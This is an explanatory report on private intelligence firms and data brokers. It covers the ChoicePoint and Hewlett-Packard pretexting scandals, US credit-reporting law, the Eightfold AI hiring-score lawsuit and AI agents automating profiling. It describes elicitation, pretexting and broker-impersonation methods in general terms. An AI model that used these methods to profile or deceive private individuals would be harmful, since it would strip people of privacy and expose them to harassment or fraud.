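# AI and commercial intelligence work: past abuses, new risks and the controls that worked

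## What private intelligence firms and data brokers sell

Private intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about people and organisations for paying clients. State agencies do similar work for governments, and many people in the private trade learned their working methods, known as tradecraft, in those agencies or in police forces, prosecutors' offices and newsrooms. Most clients want ordinary commercial information, such as whether a future partner pays its bills or where a debtor has put the money.

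Private investigators are the most familiar sellers. The United States had 36,200 licensed ones in 2019, according to a Time profile of Jules Kroll, who built the best-known investigations company. Private intelligence firms do this kind of work on a corporate scale, collecting and analysing information on people or organisations for clients, sometimes covertly. Nobody has a full count of these firms. Freethink's *How technology has transformed private espionage* reports that researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center found 70 vendors operating in more than 170 countries. Their project looks at companies selling geopolitical and security intelligence, so it may leave out firms that only do investigations.

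A data broker sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with. Four US states, including California, have set up registers of these companies. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that hundreds of brokers registered in one state are missing from the registers of others, so no single list gives the total. The paper used a California list of 522 brokers, and by May 2026 the state's register held about 570, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026). The best look inside the business is still *Data Brokers*, a 2014 study of nine companies by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used its legal power to demand answers from them. *Data Brokers* sorted their products into marketing lists, "risk mitigation" (checking identities and spotting fraud) and people-search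 websites. The nine got most of their data from other brokers, and seven of them supplied one another, so a person trying to learn how a broker got a fact would have had to trace it through a string of companies.

Surveillance vendors sell governments or companies the tools or staff to watch people, for instance by monitoring social media. The categories overlap a good deal. Investigators buy records from data brokers, and the big consultancies place analysts inside client companies.

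Law firms and corporations pay for most of the work. They hire investigators to gather evidence for disputes, run background checks and assess takeover targets. *Intelligence outsourcing for non-traditional clients* (Tucker and Robson-Morrow, 2025) describes how in-house intelligence teams at multinationals such as United Airlines and Disney also buy outside reporting on wars, unrest and crime. Governments buy too. Kuwait hired Kroll in 1991 to find Saddam Hussein's hidden wealth. *California Data Broker Registry Reveals Dozens of Brokers Selling Consumers' Data* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) counted dozens of brokers that had sold personal data to US federal agencies, police or foreign adversary countries, or shared it with them, within a year. Wealthy individuals make up the rest. The firm's founder, Jules Kroll, told Time that when a neighbour raised the price of a plot of land he wanted,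 he looked into the neighbour's past and got the land at the price he had in mind.

### From detective agencies to risk consultancies

Private intelligence is older than the state services it resembles, as the British defence institute RUSI notes in *The Role of Private Sector Intelligence in a Divided World*. In the age of sail, the insurance market Lloyd's of London ran a network of shipping informants whose incident reports were sometimes faster and more accurate than the Royal Navy's. The East India Company employed the plant collector Robert Fortune, who dressed as a Qing nobleman to steal the secrets of tea cultivation.

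The detective agency dates from around 1850, when Allan Pinkerton, a Scottish barrel-maker who had become Chicago's first full-time detective, founded his own. Pinkerton's agency chased counterfeiters and train robbers, and by the 1870s its collection of mug shots and criminal dossiers (written files on individuals) was a model for police forces, according to the Library of Congress in *The Pinkertons*. Industrialists also hired the agency to report on workers who were organising unions, and its agents clashed with strikers, most notoriously at Homestead in 1892. Congress responded in 1893 with the Anti-Pinkerton Act, which limited the government's freedom to hire staff from the agency or firms like it, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Collection Highlights*. The Act did not stop industrialists from hiring them, although it was the industrialists' commissions that had caused the trouble.

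Historians know less about this period than the agency's fame suggests. Branch offices kept their own records and often gave case files to clients, so the surviving archive covers only a small fraction of the work, as the Library of Congress explains in *The Eye That Never Sleeps* (2023). Evidence about the modern trade is also incomplete, because its failures become public through leaks and lawsuits while clients keep the records of its routine work. Any collection of known cases therefore overrepresents scandals.

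Jules Kroll founded Kroll Associates in 1972 and made the business more corporate by hiring former prosecutors, law enforcement officials, journalists and academics, according to John Jay College's *Jules B. Kroll*. Risk consultancies and investigation firms multiplied through the 1970s and 1980s as companies moved into unfamiliar markets and their lawyers wanted information to use against opponents. Kroll's company had more than 5,000 employees at its peak in 2008. By then, the information these firms worked with had changed. Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence at Harvard, told Freethink that the flood of openly available data from the early 2000s is the main dividing line in the trade's history, because open sources could now yield intelligence as valuable as secrets. Practitioners use the term open-source intelligence for intelligence drawn from sources that anyone can consult or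 buy.

Investigators need a licence in the United States, Canada and Australia, but few rules deal specifically with private intelligence, and firms answer mainly to general data-protection and computer-misuse laws. Data brokers tried to regulate themselves through an industry group, formed in 1997, that promised more openness about their practices. It shut down in 2001.

### One assignment, three techniques

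For example, a Danish maker of school furniture might pay a private intelligence firm to find out whether a family-owned wholesaler in Porto is sound before accepting its offer to distribute the furniture in Portugal.

The analyst starts with profiling, which means assembling and inferring facts about a person to describe or predict them. The company register lists the owner's other directorships. A court database shows an old rent dispute, since settled, and a trade magazine has an interview about plans to expand. Other entries in the dossier are guesses. Three late filings in one year suggest that cash was short, though a careless accountant would explain them equally well. Data brokers make similar inferences in bulk. The FTC's examples include inferring an interest in boating from a boating licence, and a category labelled "Diabetes Interest". The FTC observed that a maker of sugar-free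 food might use that label to offer discounts, and an insurer might use it to mark a person as a higher risk.

The next step is relationship mapping, which means charting the links between people and organisations to find who matters or who can be reached through whom. Investigators often draw these charts with software such as Analyst's Notebook or Maltego, which combines data from many sources. Here the chart shows that the wholesaler's largest customer belongs to the owner's cousin, so the sales figures are a little less impressive than they looked. It also shows that the wholesaler's former purchasing manager now works for a shipping company that the Danish firm already uses, which makes this person easy to approach.

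Elicitation is getting information from someone in conversation without their knowing its purpose. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* stresses that the collector avoids raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought. The US Army's manual, which Mullenix (2022) quotes in *Resistance to Elicitation and Interrogation*, focuses on the source, who is unaware of the specific purpose of the conversation. In the Porto case, the analyst meets the former manager at a trade fair and chats about the state of the furniture business. The manager, unaware that the information will go into a file, mentions that the wholesaler pays late every autumn but always pays.

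The analyst told no lies at the fair. Posing as a customer would have been pretexting, which means obtaining information by pretending to be someone else or by giving a false reason. US law began to punish pretexting for telephone records more firmly after the Hewlett-Packard scandal of 2006. Robson-Morrow told Freethink that practitioners still debate whether private operatives may misrepresent themselves to infiltrate groups that threaten a client.

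The Danish company signs, and nobody is worse off. Such checks, known as due diligence, are routine before a merger or a large contract, and much other lawful work uses the same methods. Banks compare customers with sanctions lists because paying a listed person can be a crime. Lenders use brokers' records to confirm applicants' identities. In asset tracing, investigators follow stolen or hidden money through front companies, and Kroll found more than $6 billion in its search for Saddam's fortune. Journalists, of whom Bellingcat is the best-known example, use these methods too, but they publish what they find. Thirty-one days before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the security firm Global Guardian was urging its clients to evacuate, which may have saved lives.

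### Practical obscurity and the price of a file

Nearly everything in the Porto dossier was already public, but the owner had some privacy until someone gathered the information. This is called practical obscurity, the privacy people have because finding and combining scattered public facts takes effort.

The phrase became famous through a 1989 case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. Journalists had asked under the Freedom of Information Act for any FBI "rap sheet", a summary of arrests and convictions, on a man named Medico. They argued that he had almost no privacy interest in the summary because the events in it had already been public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument. It held that records a diligent searcher might find in courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country are very different from one computerised summary, and that a compilation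 can affect privacy more than the sum of its entries.

This kind of obscurity depends largely on the cost of paying people to follow someone. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates that one FBI agent on foot costs about $50 an hour, and that the five agents needed to follow a target continuously without being noticed cost $250 an hour. Four weeks at that rate costs $168,000. Police had tracked a car by satellite for that long in *United States v. Jones*, the 2012 case that prompted the essay. In that case, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy "were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

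A little algebra shows what happens when the wages fall away. Let a client have a budget B, and let c be the cost of investigating one person. The client can then investigate

n = B / c

people, and n grows as c shrinks. The choice of targets changes too. Let v be what the client expects to gain from knowing about a particular person. It makes sense to pay only where v is greater than c, and while c was high that mostly meant business partners, opponents in large lawsuits and the occasional spouse in an expensive divorce. A lower c brings in people with a small v, such as a junior employee or a tenant, who have become no more interesting than they were before.

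The cost c, however, is the sum s + t + r, where s is the cost of finding and joining records, t is the cost of getting people to talk, and r is the cost of checking the results and of running legal risk. If only s falls, n can never rise above B / (t + r). Governments can raise r. The legal scholar Harry Surden, on whose work Bankston and Soltani build, argues that when technology removes a practical barrier to prying, lawmakers can replace it with a legal cost. Bankston and Soltani propose that courts treat a tracking method as an invasion of privacy once it is ten times cheaper than the one before. Their rule interprets the Fourth Amendment, which binds the government, so it would not restrict private clients.

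### What an AI agent can take over

AI agents are suited to the reading that used to fill an analyst's week. An agent is built on a large language model, an AI system trained on text that can read, write and converse. On its own, the model only answers what a user types. An agent uses the model to carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. The user sets a goal, the model picks an action, a program performs it (running a search or opening a file, for example), and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. *AgentPProf* (2026), a paper on tracing what agents do, notes that a single run may go through hundreds of these cycles. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, describes the same shift in state counter-espionage. Security services have long had more data than their staff could search for signs of a spy, and AI can now go through it automatically.

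In the Porto assignment, an agent could search the registers, read the Portuguese court papers, work out whether two people with the same surname are related, draw the chart and draft the dossier. Researchers have already built systems that divide the work much as an investigations team would. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one in which a coordinating agent directs others that retrieve, infer and refine facts about a person, with no human involved. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) imagines a stranger profiling someone at low cost, typically starting with little more than a name and an employer. Checking the findings is harder to automate. Strider, which uses AI to profile threats to its clients, attaches the original document to each finding so that a human analyst can verify it. The trade fair still needs a person in the room, but a language model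 can hold a similar conversation by email or chat with many former purchasing managers at once.

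## ChoicePoint, 2005: a data broker sells files to impostors

ChoicePoint, a data broker in the suburbs of Atlanta, sold personal information, including Social Security numbers, employment details and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. In the autumn of 2004 it discovered that some of these customers were identity thieves who had used pretexting against the broker itself by posing as small businesses. Fooling a bank clerk might have given a thief one person's details, but a ChoicePoint account let a thief look up thousands of people.

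According to the FTC, ChoicePoint approved applicants who had lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. Some used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. Law enforcement subpoenas had alerted ChoicePoint to fraud going back to 2001, yet the FTC alleged that it neither tightened its approvals nor monitored its subscribers. In its published privacy principles, ChoicePoint promised that "Every ChoicePoint customer must successfully complete a rigorous credentialing process." ChoicePoint later settled without admitting any of the allegations, as ThinkAdvisor (2006) reported, but it acknowledged that criminals had obtained records on more than 163,000 people.

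At least 800 of those people, about one in 200, suffered identity theft. The true number is probably higher, because victims often never learn where a thief got their details.

### How the sales came to light

The public heard about the sales in February 2005, more than four months after ChoicePoint discovered them, according to Fox News (2006). They came to light because a California law, in force since July 2003, required companies to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired sensitive data about them. No other state had such a law, and ChoicePoint first wrote only to Californians, more than 30,000 of them by the count in ABC News' *ChoicePoint Fraud Illustrates Identity Threat* (2006). Officials elsewhere demanded the same for their residents, and the national total rose to 145,000 and later to 163,000. California's law alone would have left about four in five of the people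 affected uninformed.

Most states passed a similar law within three years, and Alabama, the last, did so in 2018. These breach-notification laws are the clearest change that followed from the scandal, but they have a large gap because they apply when data reaches someone who had no right to it. If a broker sells a file to a customer who gives a true name and then uses the file to harass someone, the broker generally doesn't have to notify anyone.

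### What the settlement changed

In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and another $5 million to compensate consumers. The total was about $92 for each person affected. Insurance Journal's *FTC/ChoicePoint Reach Privacy Deal; 2005 Results Noted* (2006) also reports that the company's revenue rose 15 percent in 2005 to a record $1.1 billion, which makes the $15 million settlement equal to about five days of revenue.

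The settlement's other terms probably mattered more. ChoicePoint had to verify the identity of businesses that wanted consumer reports, visit the premises of some of them and audit how subscribers used the reports. An independent professional had to assess its security every two years until 2026. In March 2005, before the FTC acted, the company had also announced that it would stop selling sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers, to many small businesses. It expected to lose $15 million to $20 million in revenue that year as a result, at least as much as the settlement cost.

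Checking customers when they sign up does little if nobody watches the accounts afterwards. In April 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. During that time an unknown person spent 30 days searching the database and exposed the data of 13,750 people. ChoicePoint reported the breach to the FTC, paid $275,000 and agreed to report on its security every two months for two years.

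The order also bound only one company. A few years later, a Vietnamese identity thief used the method that had worked on ChoicePoint, posing as a private investigator to open an account at Court Ventures, a broker that resold access to another broker's records. The credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures in 2012, and the thief kept buying records for months afterward. A federal court sentenced the thief to 13 years in prison in 2015. Because brokers supply one another, even a careful broker's files are only as secure as they are at the least careful company that resells them. EPIC (2006), a privacy group that had complained to the FTC before the ChoicePoint settlement, had welcomed the penalty but warned that further steps were necessary.

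The FTC could fine ChoicePoint only because some of the files were credit histories. Kelley Drye's *ChoicePoint* (2006) separates the charges over reports sold to people with no right to them, which came under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, from those over lax security and misleading promises, which came under the FTC Act. The FTC Act generally does not let the agency fine a company for a first offence. A broker's risk of a fine therefore depended heavily on whether its product was a "consumer report".

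### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers

Congress passed the Act in 1970, partly out of alarm about dossiers. Sagafi, Aaronson, McNerney and colleagues (2026) recount the bill's introduction in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a suit against the hiring-software company Eightfold AI. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered their drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and the information came largely from conversations with neighbours. The description fits Retail Credit of Atlanta, which later renamed itself Equifax and spun off ChoicePoint in 1997.

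Under the Act, a consumer report is any communication by a consumer reporting agency of information bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Someone must also use the information, expect to use it or have collected it to help decide whether the person qualifies for personal credit, insurance, a job or something else the Act lists, such as a tenancy. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide such reports to third parties.

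Whether information counts as a consumer report under this definition depends mostly on what it will be used for. A note about someone's drinking is part of a consumer report if a broker sells it to an employer for screening applicants, but usually not if the broker sells it to an advertiser. The owner of the furniture wholesaler in Porto would probably have had no protection even in the United States, because the Danish company was choosing a business partner.

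Once a file is a consumer report, the agency may sell it only for a permissible purpose, meaning a reason the Act allows, and must take reasonable steps to verify who the buyer is and what the buyer wants it for. ChoicePoint's impostors had no such purpose. The agency must also follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", show people their files and the sources on request, and investigate any entry they dispute. Employers must tell an applicant in a separate document that they will obtain a report, get the applicant's authorisation, and hand over a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it.

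### Spokeo and the value of a disclaimer

The Act can apply to people-search websites, depending on how they market their profiles. Spokeo compiles profiles from phone books, social networks and other sources, including details such as age, relatives and estimated wealth. The FTC alleged that Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters and human-resources staff from 2008 to 2010, and that this made them consumer reports. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle in 2012. In 2010 it had changed its terms of service to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes the Act covers. The FTC considered this inadequate because Spokeo had done nothing to ensure that existing customers complied.

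A site can therefore stay outside the Act if it keeps away from employers, lenders and landlords and enforces its own terms. People-search sites now commonly carry disclaimers like Spokeo's. Oddly, this means people have accuracy and dispute rights when a landlord runs a background check on them, but not when an angry ex-partner searches much the same data.

A company's reports can fall outside the Act even if it calls itself a consumer reporting agency. Inside Class Actions (2022) describes a suit against The Retail Equation, which helps shops decide whether to accept returned goods. The company described itself as a consumer reporting agency that produced consumer reports, but the court found that the Act did not cover its reports because the shops were not giving customers credit by deferring a payment or debt.

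A lawsuit against Spokeo also shaped who can sue. Thomas Robins, who was looking for work, complained that his profile wrongly listed him as married, employed and well off, with a graduate degree. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury even when a company has broken the Act's procedures, and said that a wrong postcode, for example, would be unlikely to cause one. An appeals court later decided that Robins's injury was concrete enough. State courts can require less. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a ruling that plaintiffs under the Act need no concrete injury in California's courts, though other panels there disagree.

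### Is an AI score a consumer report?

The suit against Eightfold may give the first clear answer on AI. Employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use its software to sort job applications. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for several PayPal jobs through the system in December 2025 and got no interview. She and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in January 2026.

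According to Sagafi and colleagues, who represent the plaintiffs, a language model first compares an applicant's history with the job description. The software then works out features such as the overlap in skills, the likely next job title and the resemblance to people who have done well in the role. Another model, trained on tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes, combines these into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, and employers often look only at the top of the resulting list. The plaintiffs argue that this is assembling and evaluating information for employers, so applicants should have the right to see and correct it. They don't have to prove that the scores are biased. According to the National Law Review, the Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, so a class of 100,000 applicants with one violation each could claim $10 million to $100 million.

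Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April 2026. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and that the Act does not cover such software. Eightfold also told the press that it does not "scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

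Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, defends that position in more detail in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. Polenberg argues that AI models only respond to prompts, so the vendor never decides to report on anyone. This part of the argument seems weak, because ChoicePoint didn't choose its subjects either. A subscriber asked for a file and the company supplied it, which is how credit bureaus ordinarily work.

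Polenberg's comparison with database software is better. A company that sells a database does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in it. So the case may depend on whether Eightfold adds information of its own. The plaintiffs point to its privacy policy, under which it draws on sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and can keep data on one employer's applicants to evaluate candidates for other employers. Eightfold replies that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers." Both could be true, because data from one customer may help score another customer's applicants.

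The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, had addressed that situation in October 2024. Its *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) took the view that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information if it scored workers with data from public sources or other employers. The bureau suggested that collecting consumer data to train a scoring model could also count. The second reading is weaker, because a model trained on other people's careers may contain no facts about the applicant it scores.

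The bureau no longer supports either reading. It withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance on protecting workers* (2025). That month it also dropped a proposed rule that would have brought many data brokers under the Act. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the bureau dismissed six enforcement actions under the Act but continued a case against Experian over disputed errors. In October 2025 the bureau declared that the Act generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB withdraws FCRA interpretive rule and clarifies state preemption* (2025). If courts agree, states will have less room to make up for the bureau's retreat with their own laws.

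Epstein Becker Green (2026), another employers' law firm, points out that withdrawing guidance does not change the statute, so the judge must interpret the Act afresh. Eightfold had moved the case from state to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September. One open question is whether an exemption applies for companies that report only their own dealings with a person, such as a shop reporting that a customer paid on time.

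### When the dossier comes from an AI agent

If a private intelligence firm regularly uses an AI agent to write dossiers on would-be tenants for landlords, those dossiers are almost certainly consumer reports, as are those it sells to lenders or employers. The firm would have to check each client's purpose, answer disputes and follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. The accuracy duty would be awkward for a dossier full of inferences.

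The outcome is less clear when the landlord types the tenant's name into a general-purpose AI agent. The AI company looks more like Polenberg's toolmaker, particularly if its terms forbid tenant screening. The FTC's approach to Spokeo suggests that such terms matter little unless the company enforces them, as AI companies already do when they ban customers for surveillance.

The landlord could also run a freely downloadable model at home. Then there is probably no consumer reporting agency, because the landlord compiles the file and doesn't sell it. The tenant would have no right to see or correct the file, and no seller would check who was asking for it.

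## Hewlett-Packard and the phone records, 2006

Investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard (HP) obtained the phone records of its directors and of journalists in 2005 and 2006 by posing as them to their phone companies. HP wanted to know which director was leaking boardroom discussions to the press. Unlike the impostors in the ChoicePoint case, who had invented small businesses, HP's investigators impersonated real people, often using Social Security numbers as proof of identity. ChoicePoint and other data brokers sold those numbers.

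### The search for the leaker

Patricia Dunn, HP's non-executive chairman, began looking for the source of leaks in early 2005, after confidential information reached reporters at Business Week, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times. She used Security Outsourcing Solutions, an investigations firm run by Ronald DeLia that had worked for HP for years. DeLia had not found the leaker by the end of that summer. In January 2006 the technology site CNET News.com published details of a private HP management retreat, and Dunn began a second investigation. Kevin Hunsaker, the HP lawyer responsible for business ethics, directed it. Dunn later testified that the new leak may have moved another company's share price by as much as 8 percent.

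DeLia's firm sent the requests for phone records to Action Research Group, a small company in Florida, which gave them to outside contractors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012), a contractor telephoned the phone company or used its website, posed as the subscriber and gave all or part of the subscriber's Social Security number. Action Research Group required its clients to supply these numbers. An HP security manager handed over one employee's number, and DeLia's firm found others.

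According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Probes HP's Spying on Directors* (2006), an impostor opened an online account in the name of Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on HP's board, using only his home phone number and the last four digits of his Social Security number.

HP told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in September 2006 that the investigators had obtained records of hundreds of calls for nine journalists, seven current or former directors and two employees. These counts included relatives of some of them. Eight of these people's Social Security numbers had been used. Federal prosecutors later counted at least 14 HP subjects whose records had come through Action Research Group, plus 19 people of interest to its other clients. Action Research Group took in between $20,000 and $30,000 from pretexting, or about $600 to $900 per person if those 33 people were all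 of its targets.

The investigators also followed a director to Colorado, where he was giving a speech, and watched a journalist's home. They invented a disgruntled executive called Jacob and, in his name, emailed the CNET reporter Dawn Kawamoto an attachment designed to reveal the approximate location of anyone who opened it. They hoped she would forward it to her source. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, approved the false information in the email but testified that he did not remember approving the tracking attachment.

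### Warnings inside the company

The phone records helped identify George Keyworth, a long-serving director, who admitted talking to CNET. By then several people at HP had objected to the method or at least understood it. *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the transcript of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that September, includes many of their messages. Vince Nye, an HP security employee, wrote in February 2006 that obtaining the records was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked for it to stop. Hunsaker replied "I shouldn't have asked" when a colleague told him that investigators were calling phone operators "under some ruse".

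Dunn testified that she had thought the records came from publicly available sources. This is harder to believe given HP's filing, which places her on a June 2005 conference call in which DeLia's method came up and someone used the word "pretext". She was repeatedly assured that everything was lawful, but the assurances came from Hunsaker, DeLia's firm and that firm's lawyer in Massachusetts, mostly people whose own work was in question. Hurd received a draft report that described the pretexting but did not read it.

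The affair became public because one of the targets, Perkins, was rich, well connected and angry. At a board meeting on 18 May 2006, Dunn had the findings presented to all the directors, who voted to ask Keyworth to resign. Perkins, a friend of Keyworth's, resigned immediately. According to the SEC's 2007 order against HP, he objected that day mostly to exposing Keyworth before the whole board instead of warning him privately. He pressed HP about its techniques only afterwards, and learned that his own records had been taken. A journalist or junior employee would have had no comparable way of finding out. HP had announced his resignation without giving the reason, which broke disclosure rules. It admitted the pretexting in a filing on 6 September, after both Perkins and the SEC's staff had begun asking questions.

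### Who paid

HP settled with California in December 2006 for $14.5 million. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in 'pretexting' scandal* (2006) breaks this down into $13.5 million for a state fund to investigate privacy and piracy cases, $650,000 in civil penalties and $350,000 for the state's costs. HP's revenue that year was about $92 billion, so the settlement equaled less than an hour and a half of sales. HP also had to appoint an independent director to oversee ethics. Its share price fell by less than 2 percent on the day of the first admission.

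Dunn, Hunsaker, the general counsel Ann Baskins and a security manager all lost or left their jobs at HP. In October 2006 Bill Lockyer, California's attorney general, charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia and two men further down the chain, Matthew DePante of Action Research Group and the contractor Bryan Wagner. The charges included identity theft and using false pretences to obtain confidential information from a public utility, according to Fox News' *HP Executives Charged in Spying Scandal*. CNNMoney's *Now, HP is a criminal case* (2006) reported that Lockyer had found no evidence of a crime by Hurd.

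In March 2007 a judge dismissed the state charges against Dunn, who had advanced ovarian cancer. Hunsaker, DeLia and Matthew DePante each pleaded no contest to a single misdemeanour and agreed to 96 hours of community service, after which the court was to dismiss those charges too.

Federal prosecutors pursued the people at the bottom of the chain. Wagner pleaded guilty in January 2007 to conspiracy and aggravated identity theft and was sentenced almost six years later to three months in prison. Matthew DePante and his father Joseph, who owned Action Research Group, got three years' probation. Wagner's lawyer told the Associated Press, in remarks that CFO reprinted, that better-informed people had passed the work to someone who would do it: "It's a classic case of pass the buck." The sentences support his account, since the only prison term went to Wagner, the person furthest from the client.

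### The gap in the law

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 made it a crime to get customers' financial records from a bank under false pretences, but no federal statute specifically did the same for phone records. Larry Sonsini, HP's outside counsel, told the House committee that pretexting was generally not illegal outside the financial sector, though using someone's Social Security number very likely was.

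Lawyers disagreed about how far existing law covered phone pretexting. Parloff (2007), in *HP charges dismissed*, argued that California had stretched old laws to cover conduct that no statute clearly addressed, since the state banned phone pretexting only at the end of September 2006. Parloff also thought that a federal fraud charge would be abusive, because the investigators had deprived people of privacy, not of money or property. Lockyer replied that a Stanford professor whom the press often quoted against the charges had missed the key fact that phone companies are utilities in California. The California Attorney General's civil complaint against HP, *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006), accordingly relied on a Penal Code section against deceiving utilities into giving up confidential information, along with the sections on computer crime and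 identity theft.

Lockyer seems to have had the stronger argument. Wagner and the DePantes pleaded guilty to federal offences that already existed when they did the work. Fred Adler, a former state investigator on HP's IT security team, testified that he had believed in January 2006 that obtaining the records was illegal. But because every defendant settled or pleaded, no court ruled on whether the older laws applied, and a lawyer asked in 2005 could honestly have called the question unsettled.

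Congress had known about the problem for over a year. Schakowsky (2006), a member of the House from Illinois, recalled warning colleagues in July 2005. The House committee approved a bill unanimously in March 2006, but it disappeared from the schedule before a vote planned for May. The mobile carriers were willing to support a ban, at least in public. Their lawyers told the committee so, according to JURIST's *Wireless providers back pretexting ban at House hearing* (2006).

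The HP scandal led to the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, in force from January 2007. The Act makes it a felony, with up to ten years in prison, to obtain confidential phone records by certain kinds of false representation. It also covers people who sell such records, and those who buy them knowing, or having reason to know, how they were obtained. A company in HP's position can therefore no longer rely on the fact that someone else obtained the records. The Act exempts law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

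### The duty on phone companies

A criminal ban deters impostors who expect to be caught, whereas the rules the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued in April 2007 changed what an impostor would need to know. Carriers may give call records to someone who phones in only if the caller provides a password. Otherwise they must mail the records to the address on the account or call the customer back on the number they already have. Online access also requires a password, and carriers can't use biographical details such as a Social Security number to set one up. They must also tell customers when someone creates an online account or changes a password, so under these rules Perkins would have received a notice.

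In May 2006 the FTC sued several web-based companies that sold phone records, including Accusearch, a Wyoming company whose site, Abika.com, took orders from the public and passed them to outside researchers. Accusearch argued that the law on confidential phone records applied only to carriers, and that US law protected it as a website hosting content other people created. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that the FTC could stop an unfair practice whether or not another statute forbade it, and that a site that paid researchers to find confidential records was partly responsible for that content. The company had to give up almost $200,000 in profits.

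The second point bears on the Eightfold dispute, because one defence of AI vendors is that they only respond to requests. Accusearch also only responded to requests, and the court did not think this made it a bystander.

### The British investigators

Britain had a broader law but weaker penalties. The Data Protection Act 1998 made it an offence to obtain almost any personal data without the consent of the organisation holding it, so it covered phone records as well as bank records. The maximum penalty was a fine. Parliament passed a provision in 2008 that would have allowed prison sentences, but no government brought it into force.

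The Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), then the national body for such cases, investigated private investigators who specialised in deceiving banks, utilities and the tax authority into giving them data, a practice known in Britain as "blagging". Some also hacked computers. SOCA reviewed five investigations, and in one of them it identified 102 organisations and individuals involved, from 22 sectors. Law firms were the largest group, and the others included insurers, oil companies and accountants. Graham Freeman, one of the jailed investigators, said that 80 percent of his clients were blue-chip companies and high-profile individuals.

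The public learned of the list only in 2013, about five years after the investigation. SOCA gave it to a parliamentary committee on condition that the names stay secret, and told the committee that there was no proof the clients had acted illegally. That may well be right for many of them, since a law firm can buy a report without knowing how the investigator got the bank balance in it. But nobody had asked the clients, and SOCA had not told the companies that they were on the list. A former army intelligence officer whose computer the investigators had broken into in 2006 learned of the break-in in 2011.

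In 2013 the British government announced that it would license private investigators, but ten years later it still had not. By contrast, HP's directors were answering questions from Congress within a month of the first disclosure. The difference is probably due more to Perkins and an SEC rule about explaining resignations than to the wording of either country's privacy law.

### Did the open market shrink?

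In 2005, anyone with a credit card could buy other people's phone records. EPIC, the privacy group that had complained about ChoicePoint, found about 40 websites offering them that year. In January 2006 the blogger John Aravosis paid $89.95 for a list of calls made by Wesley Clark, a retired general and former presidential candidate.

Such open advertising has largely gone, but there seems to be no careful count of sellers from before and after 2007. Phone companies and state attorneys general began suing the websites in January 2006, the FTC followed in May, and the felony law and the FCC's rules both came in 2007. A seller that closed that year could have been responding to any of these. Websites that advertise are also the easiest sellers to find and sue. A contractor like Wagner, who worked through intermediaries, would not have appeared in EPIC's count.

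The duty on carriers was probably the more important control against the method used at HP. It applies to every call, whether or not anyone investigates, and it makes a Social Security number nearly useless as proof of identity. The ban raises the risk for clients with reputations to lose, and a company the size of HP has many lawyers who can now easily find the statute. Neither explanation has been properly tested.

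The carriers' identity checks have also had weaknesses. Lee, Kaiser, Mayer and Narayanan, in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), tried to move their own prepaid phone numbers to new SIM cards at five US carriers, as a thief would. All five used at least some checks that an attacker could easily defeat. Several accepted knowledge of recent calls as proof of identity, and an attacker can gain that knowledge by getting the customer to ring a particular number. The researchers were not asking for call records, so the 2007 rules may still have protected those, but someone who controls a customer's number also receives the carrier's call back.

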